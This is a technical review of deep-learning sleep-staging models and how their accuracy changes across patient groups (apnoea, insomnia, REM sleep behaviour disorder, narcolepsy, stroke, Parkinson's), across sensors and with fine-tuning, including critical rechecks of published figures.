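An AHI of 30, the threshold for severe apnoea, lowers the score by about 3 points on its own. This is small compared with the differences between patients of the same kind. A randomly chosen woman with an AHI of 30 would score higher than a randomly chosen woman without apnoea about 40% of the time.

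In the same equation, being male lowers performance by about 1.1 points when everything else is equal. The men in Bern also had more apnoea and more limb movements than the women, which lowers performance for them by roughly another point. A simple comparison of men with women would therefore show about twice the gap due to sex alone.

Expected F1 falls most for N2, from 0.84 to 0.80 as AHI rises from 0 to 30, and by about 0.02 for each of the other stages. The F1 distribution also includes a small probability of a score of exactly zero, which is about 5% for N3 (deep sleep). On roughly one night in 20, SOMNUS and the human scorer did not agree on a single epoch of deep sleep.

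The 3 points may understate the effect of apnoea. Fewer than 1% of the people in the registry are healthy, so most of those with a low AHI were at the clinic for something else, such as insomnia or excessive sleepiness. Some of these conditions also lower model scores. SOMNUS's lowest score across its 17 training datasets, 68.7%, was on one that included people with narcolepsy. The regression therefore compares apnoea with other sleep disorders more than with good sleep. It also assumes that each additional 10 interruptions per hour have the same effect, whereas the Brisbane scores dropped sharply only in severe apnoea. It has no interaction term for age and apnoea, so it can't show whether apnoea lowers scores more at 80 than at 40.

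### What is left of the age effect

The effect of age is given as a curve instead of a coefficient because it changes direction over a lifetime. With AHI and PLMI set to zero, macro-F1 was lower in the youngest and oldest patients in all four models (the three architectures and SOMNUS). Scores for N1 and N2 were worse at both ends of the age range, and scores for N3 were worse in older adults. Scores for REM and N3 also became much less predictable for individual patients.

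Apnoea explains only part of the age gap, and the registry's figures allow a rough estimate of how much. The correlation between age and AHI is 0.30, and the standard deviations are 19.2 for AHI and 18.2 years for age, so AHI rises by about 3 per decade. A 75-year-old therefore has on average nine or ten more interruptions per hour than a 45-year-old, which lowers macro-F1 by about 0.9 points in the equation. The additional limb movements lower it by another 0.4. In earlier experiments by Fiorillo and colleagues on the same registry, the shared model scored almost five points lower in the elderly than in the middle-aged. The models and age bands don't match exactly, but apnoea and limb movements together seem to account for perhaps a quarter of that drop.

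Dei Rossi and colleagues attribute the decline in old age to other illnesses that their regression leaves out, and the decline in children to sleep patterns and scoring rules that differ from those of adults. They didn't test either explanation. Slow waves are smaller in old age, which pushes epochs below the 75-microvolt threshold for N3 and could also explain the fall in N3 scores.

The result is compatible with the conclusion of Fiorillo and colleagues that a network does not need to know a patient's age, since a model can do worse in old people even if knowing their age does not help it. But the group, which includes Fiorillo, has changed its view. It now calls its earlier way of giving the network the age "sub-optimal" and recommends training that explicitly takes age and illness into account. It has not yet shown that a better method closes the gap.

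### Errors in minutes

The same kind of regression can estimate the errors in a night's summary measures. The outcome is now the model's value minus the human scorer's, so a negative number means the model's value was too low. These are the expected errors in minutes for a woman of 50 with no apnoea or limb movements.

| | U-Sleep | DeepResNet | SleepTransformer | SOMNUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total sleep time | −8 | −9 | −10 | −9 |
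| N1 | −26 | −26 | −29 | −28 |
| N2 | +43 | +43 | +23 | +37 |
| N3 | −29 | −30 | −10 | −23 |
| REM | +3 | +3 | +6 | +4 |
| Awake after falling asleep | +6 | +6 | +6 | +6 |

Dei Rossi and colleagues write in their text that N1 was overestimated by 26 to 29 minutes, but their table gives these errors minus signs. The table must be right, because the errors in the four sleep stages have to add up to the error in total sleep time. For SOMNUS, the sum is −28 + 37 − 23 + 4 = −10 minutes, close to the −9 in the table. If the N1 error were +28, the sum would be +46.

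The models' estimate of total sleep time is only 9 minutes off because much larger errors cancel out. The models score almost half an hour of N1 and 10 to 30 minutes of deep sleep as N2.

The models probably miss N1 because they smooth over brief changes in sleep stage. They produce about five fewer stage changes per hour than the human scorers, so they tend to skip the short stretches of N1 between wake and N2. Apnoea produces many such stretches, and the N1 error grows by about 6 minutes for every 10 additional interruptions per hour. For the same woman with an AHI of 30, SOMNUS would underestimate N1 by 45 minutes and total sleep by 15 minutes, and overestimate N2 by 48 minutes. The N1 error also varies about a third more between patients at that AHI.

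The error for deep sleep seems to go the other way. It shrinks slightly with apnoea, from −23 to −21 minutes, and is about 6 minutes smaller in men than in women. Patients with apnoea tend to have less deep sleep to miss, so the smaller error does not mean better detection. Their F1 for N3 falls as AHI rises.

### Why combining the models did not help

SOMNUS beat its individual members in about 95% of comparisons across 24 datasets, but its macro-F1 was no fairer across AHI levels. The AHI coefficient for macro-F1 is −0.05 in SOMNUS and in each of the three architectures. SOMNUS also did not have the smallest error in any summary measure for the baseline patient.

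In the table of errors, the three architectures' errors for N2 average 36.5 minutes, and SOMNUS's error is 36.6. For deep sleep, the figures are −22.8 and −22.7. Averaging removes errors in different directions, such as one network's odd mistake on one epoch, but not an error that all the members make in the same direction.

Choosing the best architecture does not solve the problem either. SleepTransformer had by far the smallest error for deep sleep, but it also had the largest error in total sleep time and the largest gap in macro-F1 between men and women. Dei Rossi and colleagues conclude that the disparities come from the data and that better network designs alone won't remove them. This is a reasonable reading because the three architectures trained on the same recordings, but patients who are equally hard for all three to classify, or labels that are equally uncertain for all three,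 would produce the same pattern.

### Five experts on the same nights

Recordings scored by several people can help distinguish these explanations. SOMNUS beat the average expert on the Dreem Open Datasets, which contain recordings from 25 healthy volunteers and 55 patients with sleep apnoea, each scored by five experts. Dei Rossi and colleagues also report results for each sleep stage.

| F1 against the consensus (%) | Average expert, healthy | Average expert, apnoea | SOMNUS, healthy | SOMNUS, apnoea |
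|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 78.6 | 72.7 | 85.2 | 80.2 |
| Wake | 84.3 | 90.8 | 91.8 | 94.3 |
| N1 | 50.3 | 44.9 | 60.9 | 55.3 |
| N2 | 88.9 | 85.6 | 93.5 | 91.6 |
| N3 | 78.5 | 56.9 | 84.1 | 68.5 |
| REM | 90.8 | 85.6 | 95.8 | 91.1 |

The best expert in each dataset scored 80.8% on the healthy volunteers and 75.9% on the apnoea patients, a drop of 4.9 points. SOMNUS dropped by 5.0 points. For both, wake is easier to score in the apnoea patients and deep sleep (N3) is much harder. N3 alone accounts for about 3 of the 5 points SOMNUS loses and more than 4 of the 6 the average expert loses.

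On these recordings, then, the model has no more trouble with apnoea patients than people do. If experts can't agree on what is deep sleep in these patients, the model can learn little from more labels of the same kind. But a developer who saw only the fall from 85.2% to 80.2% might try to fix the model with more apnoea data, as later experiments did by retraining on apnoea patients.

The evidence for this is weaker than the matching numbers make it look. Each drop has a standard error of about 2 points because the datasets are small. The two groups also differ in more than apnoea. The volunteers averaged 35 years old and were recorded at a French military research institute, while the patients averaged 46 and were recorded at Stanford with different equipment.

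The equipment may matter a great deal, because the networks inside SOMNUS reacted very differently to the change of dataset. These are their κ values against the consensus:

| | Healthy (France) | Apnoea (Stanford) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expert | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| U-Sleep networks combined | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| SleepTransformer networks combined | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| SOMNUS | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.04 |

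The SleepTransformer networks did better than the U-Sleep networks on the healthy volunteers but much worse on the apnoea patients, where they fell below the average expert. A difference in the Stanford signals is a more likely cause than apnoea, because apnoea should also have reduced SleepTransformer's performance more than U-Sleep's in Bern, where the two had the same AHI coefficient.

Dei Rossi and colleagues trained a SleepTransformer only on the Sleep Heart Health Study, a large US dataset in which most participants have apnoea or another breathing disorder. It reached a κ of 0.76 on new recordings from that study, but 0.30 on the healthy French volunteers and −0.04 on the Stanford apnoea patients, which is no better than chance. Training mostly on people with disordered breathing did not help the model with apnoea patients recorded elsewhere. The equal drops of SOMNUS and the best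 expert may therefore combine a real difficulty that affects both with an equipment effect that most of the SOMNUS networks happened to withstand.

Disagreement between the networks, combined with a measure of how undecided SOMNUS was, helped predict the epochs on which the human experts disagreed. The AUROC was 0.82 in the healthy volunteers and 0.83 in the apnoea patients. The measure of indecision alone had an AUROC of 0.81 in the volunteers but 0.75 in the patients, so comparing several networks was most useful in the harder group. A clinic could use the combined signal to send doubtful epochs to a human scorer, but it would not catch errors that all the networks make together, such as the missing deep sleep.

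### Whether the errors matter for diagnosing apnoea

Michal Bechny, who ran the regressions for SOMNUS, had developed the method with colleagues. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bechny et al., 2025) applied it to two existing sleep staging tools, a version of U-Sleep and the open-source YASA. The table gives each tool's average error and the range of errors for the middle 80% of recordings. Stage errors are in percentage points of the time after falling asleep.

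| Error (tool − human) | U-Sleep, average | U-Sleep, middle 80% | YASA, average | YASA, middle 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total sleep time (minutes) | +5 | −12 to +26 | −37 | −82 to −6 |
| REM latency (minutes) | 0 | −46 to +45 | −18 | −113 to +51 |
| N1 (points) | −5.4 | −14.4 to +1.5 | −10.8 | −23.4 to −1.7 |
| N2 (points) | +9.0 | 0.0 to +20.0 | +4.5 | −5.0 to +15.3 |
| N3 (points) | −3.1 | −10.2 to +2.8 | −2.5 | −9.7 to +3.2 |

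Both tools underestimate N1 and N3 and overestimate N2, as do all the models of Dei Rossi and colleagues. The averages can also be very misleading for an individual patient. U-Sleep's average error in REM latency is close to zero, but it is off by about 45 minutes or more in a fifth of recordings.

*Beyond accuracy* also reports age-related errors in both tools and interprets them as a sign of missing input information or unbalanced training data. Missing information can't fully explain YASA's age-related errors if the team ran its full version, which, according to *An open-source, high-performance tool for automated sleep staging*, takes the patient's age and sex as inputs.

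Despite these errors, Bechny and colleagues conclude that both tools are "non-inferior" to human scoring for assessing sleep apnoea risk from the measures they produce, meaning that they are not worse by more than an accepted margin. This is plausible because diagnosing apnoea depends little on the details of sleep staging. The AHI depends on staging only through total sleep time, so scoring N3 as N2 doesn't change it.

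But a large enough error in total sleep time can still change a diagnosis near a threshold. A patient with 80 interruptions and 338 minutes of sleep, the average human-scored time in that study, has an AHI of 14.2, which is mild apnoea. U-Sleep's average of 344 minutes gives 14.0, also mild, but YASA's average of 301 minutes gives 15.9, which is moderate. The reassurance also applies only to apnoea. A doctor who uses the same night to judge deep sleep, or to look for the very early REM sleep that suggests narcolepsy, depends on the measures in which these tools make their largest errors.

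## One sleep staging model trained three ways for four patient groups

SOMNUS and the human experts both performed worse on apnoea patients, by about the same amount, but a change of equipment made that comparison harder to interpret. Retraining is a more direct way to test whether a model scores badly in a group only because its training data contained too few such patients. If so, training it on them should raise the score. Van Der Aar, Van Den Ende and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Deep transfer learning for automated single-lead EEG sleep staging*, using one small network and patients from a single Dutch sleep clinic.

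### The same network, three kinds of training

The network, TinySleepNet, has 1.3 million adjustable weights and stages sleep from one EEG channel, the voltage difference between two electrodes on the head. The team tested it on 60 healthy sleepers, 60 people with insomnia, 60 with mild to moderate apnoea (an AHI of 5 to 30) and 22 with REM sleep behaviour disorder. They excluded patients with a second known sleep disorder and matched the three groups of 60 by age, with mean ages of 42 to 44. They did not match the groups by sex, and 80% of the apnoea patients were men, compared with 43% of the healthy sleepers.

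The three training strategies differ in which recordings they use to train the network. In pretraining, the network learns from the clinic's 94 healthy sleepers, and the team applies it unchanged to each patient group. Training from scratch uses only the target group, which meant 48 patients for apnoea and insomnia. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained network and continues training it on at most 24 target patients. The 60 healthy test subjects were among the 94, but cross-validation ensured that no subject was scored by a version of the network trained on their data.

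Fine-tuning can easily go wrong with so few patients. The learning rate sets how much a network shifts its weights at each step to bring its labels closer to the human ones. The team cut this rate tenfold, from 0.0001 to 0.00001, so that a handful of patients would adjust what the network had already learned without overwriting it. Developers often freeze a network's early layers as well, but here freezing made the network overfit, or begin to memorise the tuning patients, sooner, so the team let every layer change. They also used early stopping, which means checking the network on a few separate validation patients and keeping the version that does best. Fine-tuning reached its best version after 5 to 35 rounds of training, while the other two strategies took at least 80.

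Other groups had already tried versions of the method for sleep staging in 2017 and 2018, and Phan, Chén and colleagues (2019) studied it systematically in *Towards More Accurate Automatic Sleep Staging via Deep Transfer Learning*. They pretrained two networks on 200 people, fine-tuned them on three small datasets and compared several choices of which layers to update. One network needed its feature-detecting layers retrained, while the other often did as well when only its final layer changed. They estimated that about 11 to 13 people are enough for fine-tuning when the feature-detecting layers have to adapt. In a dataset with ages from 18 to 79, adding more people sometimes lowered the test accuracy. Phan and colleagues suspected that fine-tuning on people much older or younger than the test patients does more harm than good.

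### Apnoea and insomnia patients gained almost nothing

These are the mean κ values per patient when the test recordings used the same electrodes as the pretraining data (F3-M2, a frontal electrode measured against one behind the opposite ear).

| | Healthy | Insomnia | Apnoea | REM sleep behaviour disorder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People tested | 60 | 60 | 60 | 22 |
| Pretrained on healthy sleepers | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.60 |
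| Trained from scratch on the group | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Pretrained, then fine-tuned on the group | not tested | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Gap to 0.84 before fine-tuning | – | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Gap to 0.84 after fine-tuning | – | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Share of gap closed | – | 14% | 10% | 29% |

A network trained on no apnoea patients scored 0.74 on them, as did one trained only on apnoea patients. Fine-tuning added 0.01, which the team could not distinguish from chance, and the results for insomnia followed the same pattern. The shares of 14% and 10% are therefore best read as roughly zero. The 0.10 gap between healthy sleepers and apnoea patients is too large to be chance, at more than six times its standard error.

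Training from scratch lowered the healthy sleepers' score from 0.84 to 0.82, probably because the network had fewer recordings to learn from, and left the apnoea patients' score unchanged. The apnoea gap therefore narrows further, from 0.10 to 0.08, if it is measured against the healthy sleepers' score from the same strategy.

The size of the gap also depends on the comparison group. The clinic recruited healthy sleepers with no known medical, psychiatric or sleep disorder, and the model scored unusually well on them. Its score for apnoea patients was only 0.03 lower than for insomnia patients. This fits the small effect of apnoea in the Bern registry, where the comparison is also mostly between patients.

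### REM sleep behaviour disorder and the missing 0.08

Fine-tuning clearly helped the 22 people with REM sleep behaviour disorder. Their mean κ rose by 0.07, and the number of patients above 0.6, which the team treats as the threshold for substantial agreement, rose from 11 to 20. Tuning on only six patients gave a mean κ of 0.65, compared with 0.66 for 12 patients and 0.67 for 18. Training from scratch on 18 patients gave 0.58, no better than the network trained only on healthy people.

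The gain reported in the abstract is much larger, an average of 0.15 across two experiments. In the other experiment, the team tested the network on a different channel, F3-F4. This channel measures one side of the forehead region against the other and resembles what a sleep headband records. The pretrained network had learned only from F3-M2.

| κ on the F3-F4 channel | Healthy | Insomnia | Apnoea | REM sleep behaviour disorder |
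|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on F3-M2 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Trained from scratch on F3-F4 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| Fine-tuned on F3-F4 | not tested | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Here the patients with REM sleep behaviour disorder gained 0.23, and the mean of 0.07 and 0.23 is 0.15. Most of the 0.23 has nothing to do with their disorder. Insomnia and apnoea patients gained 0.17 from the same step, although fine-tuning had done nothing for them on the familiar channel. Taking that 0.17 away leaves 0.06, close to the 0.07 on the matched electrode. Both experiments therefore point to a gain of 0.06 or 0.07 from training on this patient group, less than half of what the abstract suggests. (The abstract also applies the 0.15 to both alternatives, but against training from scratch the average gain was 0.08.)

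Changing the electrode hurt performance mainly in deep sleep (N3). Slow waves reach both sides of the forehead at once, so subtracting one side's signal from the other's probably shrinks them. On the new channel, the pretrained network labelled between 46% and 61% of N3 epochs as N2.

The pretrained network also hid the apnoea gap on F3-F4. It scored 0.53 in both healthy sleepers and apnoea patients, so a stratified evaluation would have shown no gap. After retraining, both groups scored much higher and the gap reappeared at 0.07. Equal scores can mean that a model works equally badly for everyone. Van Der Aar and colleagues found no significant difference between the three age-matched groups under pretraining, but their test combined the two channels, which hid the clear gap on F3-M2.

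The patients with REM sleep behaviour disorder averaged 65 years, against 42 for the healthy test group and 36 for the pretraining sleepers, none of whom was older than 64. Fine-tuning may therefore have adapted the network to older brains as much as to the disorder. Two findings suggest that age is not the only factor. An earlier study the team cites found a κ of 0.54 in patients with the disorder and 0.73 in healthy people of the same age. Baumert's adult-trained network also lost almost no performance in older adults, although its training group was far larger and included people up to age 74.

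The disorder makes staging harder for the network because patients keep their muscle tone in REM sleep, and the frontal electrode may pick up the muscle activity. Across all the strategies and both channels, the network found only 26% to 62% of the patients' REM epochs. It can therefore reach a mean κ of 0.67 and still miss more than a third of REM sleep, the stage in which the disorder appears.

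### Unfamiliar patients and harder patients

A model can score low on a group of patients because its training data contained nobody like them, or because they are harder to stage even for a model trained on similar patients. If training on the group removes part of the gap, that part was due to unfamiliarity, and whatever remains has another cause. By this test, apnoea and insomnia patients were harder to stage but hardly unfamiliar, while patients with REM sleep behaviour disorder were both harder to stage and unfamiliar. In Baumert's results on age, children were unfamiliar to the adult-trained network, whereas deep sleep in older adults stayed hard to detect even after training on older adults.

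How hard a patient group is to stage depends on the signal, the amount of data and the labels. Van Der Aar and colleagues note that their training sets may have been too small to cover the variety of sleep in apnoea and insomnia. They also used a frontal channel, which misses the activity at the back of the head that helps to identify N1, and people with broken sleep have more N1. Better sensors might therefore narrow the gap even if training on more patients would not. But too little training data is unlikely to be the main problem for apnoea, since SOMNUS was trained on 17 datasets and its score still fell as AHI rose.

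Disagreement between human scorers also limits how well a model can perform. The team knew of no study of how well scorers agree on patients with REM sleep behaviour disorder. If they agree as poorly as they do in Parkinson's disease, which is closely linked to the disorder, much of the remaining gap of 0.17 may be impossible to close through any training.

A clinic can improve the model a lot with a dozen scored recordings from a patient group that is unfamiliar to it. If the group is instead harder to stage, more recordings of the same kind probably won't help much, and the money may be better spent on extra sensors or on human review of doubtful epochs.

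### Narcolepsy

Narcolepsy is a disorder of severe daytime sleepiness in which REM sleep often starts within minutes of falling asleep. It is a natural candidate for fine-tuning because it is rare in training data. In *Improving automatic sleep stage scoring for narcolepsy through fine-tuning*, Thrainsson, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pretrained a network on 154 people without narcolepsy, fine-tuned it on 76 patients, and tested it on 23 others, 15 with narcolepsy and 8 borderline cases.

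| | Before fine-tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| κ, all stages | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| κ, N1 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| N1 epochs found | 45% | 56% |
| κ, REM | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Specificity for REM | 93% | 97% |

The overall gain is small, but the improvement in REM specificity matters more than it looks. On a night with 800 epochs outside REM, false REM labels would fall from 56 to 24. Even one false REM epoch soon after sleep onset can look like the early REM sleep that suggests narcolepsy.

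It is less clear that the network learned about narcolepsy. Only 7 of the 76 tuning patients had the disease, while 23 were borderline cases and the rest had insomnia, apnoea or other sleep disorders. The gain could have come from a wider range of disturbed sleep or simply from more data. The team did not report a score for healthy people, so it is unknown how much of the gap fine-tuning closed. General-purpose tools had already done about as well on similar patients. *Overview of the hypnodensity approach to scoring sleep* cites a comparison by Cesari and colleagues in which two such tools, Stanford-STAGES and YASA, reached κ values of 0.747 and 0.755 in patients with disorders of excessive sleepiness. The comparison is loose because the patients and scorers differed, but it suggests that fine-tuning brought a modest network up to the usual level.

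### A chest patch worn at home

Changing the sensor can lower a model's accuracy more than changing the patients. Phan and colleagues tested a network that was 84.5% accurate on its own dataset. Its accuracy was 81% on people recorded from slightly different scalp electrodes, but 10.6% on twelve people recorded with a strip of electrodes behind the ear. Fine-tuning on the ear recordings raised accuracy to 75.3%.

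Most studies change patients and sensors at once, which makes the source of a gap hard to identify. In *Longitudinal cardiorespiratory wearable sleep staging in the home*, Davidson, Carter and colleagues (2026) studied people with insomnia and depressive symptoms who slept at home wearing an adhesive chest patch. The patch records the heart's electrical activity and chest movements, from which the team extracted a breathing signal. Their network, wav2sleep, had already been trained on more than 10,000 sleep-laboratory recordings. It classifies each epoch as wake, light sleep (N1 and N2 together), deep sleep or REM. Thirteen people supplied enough usable data, totalling 105 nights. For each person in turn, the team fine-tuned the network on ten of the others, used the remaining two for early stopping and tested it on that person.

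κ rose from 0.554 to 0.679 and accuracy from 68.0% to 77.1%. Accuracy also became more even between people, with its standard deviation falling from 11.3 to 5.9 points. Nearly all of this came from deep sleep. Before fine-tuning the network found 40% of the deep-sleep epochs and labelled 59% of them as light sleep. Afterwards it found 75%. Its accuracy on light sleep fell from above 80% to 74%.

The labels explain much of this pattern. The expert scored signals from a home EEG device with a single electrode in the middle of the forehead. Slow waves have a higher amplitude there than at the central electrodes used for most of the pretraining labels, so more epochs pass the 75-microvolt threshold for N3, or deep sleep. The expert labelled 35% of all epochs as deep sleep, whereas the figure for the Dutch clinic's insomnia patients was 15%. Davidson and colleagues therefore attribute the poor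 initial result to the sensors and to how the expert's labels were produced, and the network's errors are consistent with that explanation.

There was no healthy group wearing the same patch, so the study alone cannot rule out an effect of insomnia. But fine-tuning did not significantly improve results for insomnia patients in the Dutch experiment, where the clinic and the electrodes stayed the same, so a shift in the device and the labels is a much more likely explanation here. The improvement means that the tuned network agrees better with labels from a forehead electrode, and a patient who switched from a laboratory recording to this system could appear to gain deep sleep without sleeping any differently. The network tracked total sleep time equally well with and without fine-tuning.

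### Stroke patients in Bangalore

Accuracy dropped most for stroke patients. In *AI Generalisation Gap In Comorbid Sleep Disorder Staging*, Bose, Maiti and colleagues (2026) released iSLEEPS, a set of overnight recordings from 100 stroke patients at a hospital in Bangalore, 61 of whom had moderate or severe apnoea. They trained a network on 329 typical sleepers from the Sleep Heart Health Study. Its accuracy was 87.8% on new people from that study and 55.1% on the stroke patients. The same design trained on stroke patients reached 74.7%, with a κ of 0.64, which closed 60% of the 32.7-point gap between the two groups.

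Bose and colleagues see the drop as a failure to generalise from healthy people to patients. Stroke can change the EEG, such as by altering spindles and slow waves, but the hospital, country, equipment and scorers changed along with the patients. The network that Dei Rossi and colleagues trained only on data from the same study had also failed on healthy French volunteers, so a collapse of this kind can happen without stroke.

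The team could tell stroke patients from healthy sleepers with 100% accuracy using the average length of an unbroken run of one stage. This perfect separation also suggests that differences in scoring helped distinguish the groups, especially as human scorers had labelled the healthy recordings under the older manual.

Suva, Abha and colleagues (2026), in *MM-Net*, found that two of the 100 recordings were of the same night and removed one. When they reran the network of Bose and colleagues on their own split of the patients, the retrained score was 69.6%, not 74.7%, which lowers the share of the gap closed from 60% to 44%. They also trained and tested a range of networks on the stroke patients and, separately, on healthy sleepers from a public collection.

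| Accuracy | Trained and tested on healthy sleepers | Trained and tested on stroke patients | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinySleepNet | 82.4% | 67.6% | 14.8 |
| Network of Bose and colleagues, rerun | 82.9% | 69.6% | 13.3 |
| AttnSleep | 83.3% | 71.6% | 11.7 |
| MM-Net | 86.4% | 76.3% | 10.1 |

TinySleepNet is the network from the Dutch experiment. MM-Net is the team's own design. It adds breathing and heart signals and starts from a large pretrained EEG model. Every network in the table scored at least 10 points lower on the stroke patients, even after training on them. Judged by retraining, these patients were both unfamiliar to the networks and harder to stage.

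It is not clear what makes the stroke group harder. MM-Net's accuracy was 78.4% in the stroke patients without apnoea and 75.8% in those with severe apnoea, with no significant trend across the severity groups. Accuracy also did not fall with stroke severity, although only 12 patients had more than a minor stroke. If apnoea or brain injury were the main cause, accuracy should have been clearly lower in the worst-affected patients. Something shared by the whole group, such as the equipment or the hospital's scoring, would fit these results better.

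In an experiment in the opposite direction, Suva and colleagues applied the stroke-trained MM-Net without retraining to ISRUC-Sleep, a public collection with both patients and healthy adults. It reached 73.0% in 100 patients with sleep disorders, against 80.3% for a version trained on such patients from the same collection. In ten healthy adults it reached 70.9%, against 77.9% for a version trained within the collection. The healthy group was small, but the loss was about seven points in both groups, so it seems to come from the change of hospital and dataset rather than from disease.

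More labelled patients from Bangalore would probably help only a little. In *Towards wearable-scale, transition-aware sleep staging for clinical populations* (2026), a newer network reached a κ of 0.65 on iSLEEPS with labels for a quarter of the training patients and 0.68 with labels for all of them. *SleepStageNet* (Alhazmi, 2026) reports that a trained technologist scored the recordings. A second expert's labels for the same nights would show how much of the remaining gap any model could close.

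## Adapting a sleep staging model to Parkinson's disease

Strøm and colleagues had a second expert score some of their recordings of people with Parkinson's disease, a check missing from the Bangalore stroke data. They also tested their fine-tuned model at a clinic that had supplied no training data and reported scores for people with and without the disease. This makes the study useful for asking how much of a Parkinson's performance gap comes from the disease and how much from the clinic, the scorer and the choice of controls.

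### What the disease does to a night's sleep

In REM sleep behaviour disorder the muscles don't go slack during REM sleep, so patients shout, kick or act out their dreams in other ways. Doctors call the disorder isolated when the patient has no diagnosed neurological disease, but it is usually an early sign of one. Strøm and colleagues cite follow-up studies in which 73% to 90% of people with the isolated form developed Parkinson's disease or a closely related illness within 12 to 14 years. Many people who already have Parkinson's also have the disorder. *Sleep disorders in Parkinson's disease, an early and multiple problem* reports definite cases in 25% of 162 people with early-stage Parkinson's.

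A diagnosis requires an overnight recording with video. Someone has to find the REM sleep in the recording and measure how much muscle activity occurs during it, so errors in staging REM carry over into the diagnosis.

Parkinson's disease changes the signals in ways that blur the borders between sleep stages, as the scoring features listed in *Basal Ganglia Local Field Potentials as a Potential Biomarker for Sleep Disturbance* show. N1 begins when the waking rhythm of 8 to 12 waves per second fades, so a patient whose rhythm has slowed can look drowsy while awake. N2 is marked by spindles and K-complexes (sharp, tall waves lasting more than half a second), so a patient with few of either shows little sign of having left N1. The brain waves of REM sleep resemble those of wakefulness, so scorers rely on darting eyes and a slack chin muscle, but a patient with both conditions may show neither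 sign.

Sleep changes in Parkinson's disease may be small at first. *Lack of Polysomnographic Non-REM Sleep Changes in Early Parkinson's Disease* (Diederich, Rufra and colleagues, 2013) compared 33 patients who had had the disease for three years or less with 37 controls of the same age. Total sleep time, awakenings and breathing interruptions were similar. The clear difference was in REM sleep, when muscles were slack 80% of the time in patients and 93% in controls.

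Cooray, Andreotti and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of REM Sleep Behaviour Disorder by Automated Polysomnography Analysis*, trained a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) to stage sleep from 156 hand-designed measures of brain waves, eye movements and chin muscle activity. It reached a κ of 0.73 in 53 healthy people and 0.54 in 53 patients of similar age. It detected 83% of REM sleep in the healthy group but 45% in the patients, and it classified most of the patients' missed REM epochs as N2 or wake.

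Strøm and colleagues cite this as evidence that models which do well in healthy people can fail in patients. However, all the healthy recordings came from an archive in Montreal, and all the patients' recordings came from an Oxford hospital and a public database. This weakens the evidence, because the 0.19 gap may reflect differences between the collections as well as between the groups of people.

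### Fine-tuning U-Sleep on 339 nights

Strøm and colleagues started from U-Sleep, which uses one brain-wave channel and one eye channel. Because it has no chin-muscle input, muscles that fail to relax can't mislead it as directly as they could mislead Cooray's random forest, although muscle activity can still leak into the other electrodes.

They retrained the network on 19,236 public recordings of nearly 15,000 people from 12 datasets. The original U-Sleep's training data also included recordings made at the Danish Center for Sleep Medicine. They excluded these so the clinic could serve as a hold-out site, since the same people might otherwise have appeared in both training and testing.

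The fine-tuning data came from 112 people with Parkinson's disease, 138 with isolated REM sleep behaviour disorder and 89 controls, recorded at two research centres, one in Aarhus and one run jointly by Cologne and Bonn. The team also trained on ten nights from people with an unclear diagnosis but left these out of the results. They cut the learning rate to a tenth of its starting value in pretraining and evaluated the model with ten-fold cross-validation, which produced ten networks. They also tuned separate versions on nights from one centre alone.

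An earlier version of *Fully-automated sleep staging* (Strøm, Skjærbæk and colleagues, 2026) gives the scores for each centre. The table shows mean κ per night, with the median in brackets.

| | Pretrained | Fine-tuned on both research centres | Fine-tuned on that centre's own nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public test recordings | 0.82 | – | – |
| Aarhus | 0.65 (0.67) | 0.72 (0.73) | 0.72 (0.74) |
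| Cologne–Bonn | 0.67 (0.69) | 0.76 (0.76) | 0.76 (0.77) |
| Danish hold-out clinic | 0.60 (0.64) | 0.64 (0.69) | 0.66 (0.70) |

Across the two research centres combined, κ rose from 0.66 before fine-tuning to 0.74 after. All five stages improved, and N1 improved most, from an F1 of 0.39 to 0.52. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 57% of sleep as N2 and 12% as N3 (deep sleep), compared with 50% and 18% for the human scorers. Afterwards it scored 52% as N2 and 14% as N3. (The paper's table has the labels of these two rows swapped, as its breakdown by patient group shows.) Fine-tuning therefore reduced the familiar tendency to score deep sleep as N2 but did not remove it. A few of the night's summary measures moved slightly further from the human values. REM latency moved most, from 124 minutes, which matched the human average, to 118.

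### The controls gained as much as the patients

Strøm and colleagues attribute the drop from 0.82 to 0.66 to applying the model to people with Parkinson's disease and REM sleep behaviour disorder. The supplement to the earlier version of the paper breaks the research centres' scores down by patient group, and this breakdown suggests a different cause.

| Mean κ at the research centres | Controls | Isolated REM sleep behaviour disorder | Parkinson's without the disorder | Parkinson's with the disorder |
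|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Gap to controls before | – | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.01 |
| Gap to controls after | – | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

The pretrained model scored 0.67 on the controls, who had no neurodegenerative disease. This was 0.15 below its result on the public recordings, so almost all of the drop occurred without Parkinson's disease. Fine-tuning also improved the score by 0.08 in controls, as much as in patients, so most of what the network learned from the 339 nights was not specific to Parkinson's. It may have adapted to the centres' equipment, their scorers, or the sleep of people in their sixties with disturbed nights. Patients in the Dutch experiment on REM sleep behaviour disorder gained a similar 0.07, but that experiment had no fine-tuned control group to show whether the gain was specific to the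 disorder.

The gaps in the table are too small to interpret. Gaps of 0.01 to 0.03 are within two standard errors of zero, and the different mix of centres in each group could produce them. Most of the Parkinson's patients were from Aarhus (83 of 112), and most of the controls were from Cologne–Bonn (74 of 89). The fine-tuned model scored higher at Cologne–Bonn for every group. If it had done equally well on all groups within each centre, the controls would still have averaged 0.75 and the Parkinson's patients 0.73.

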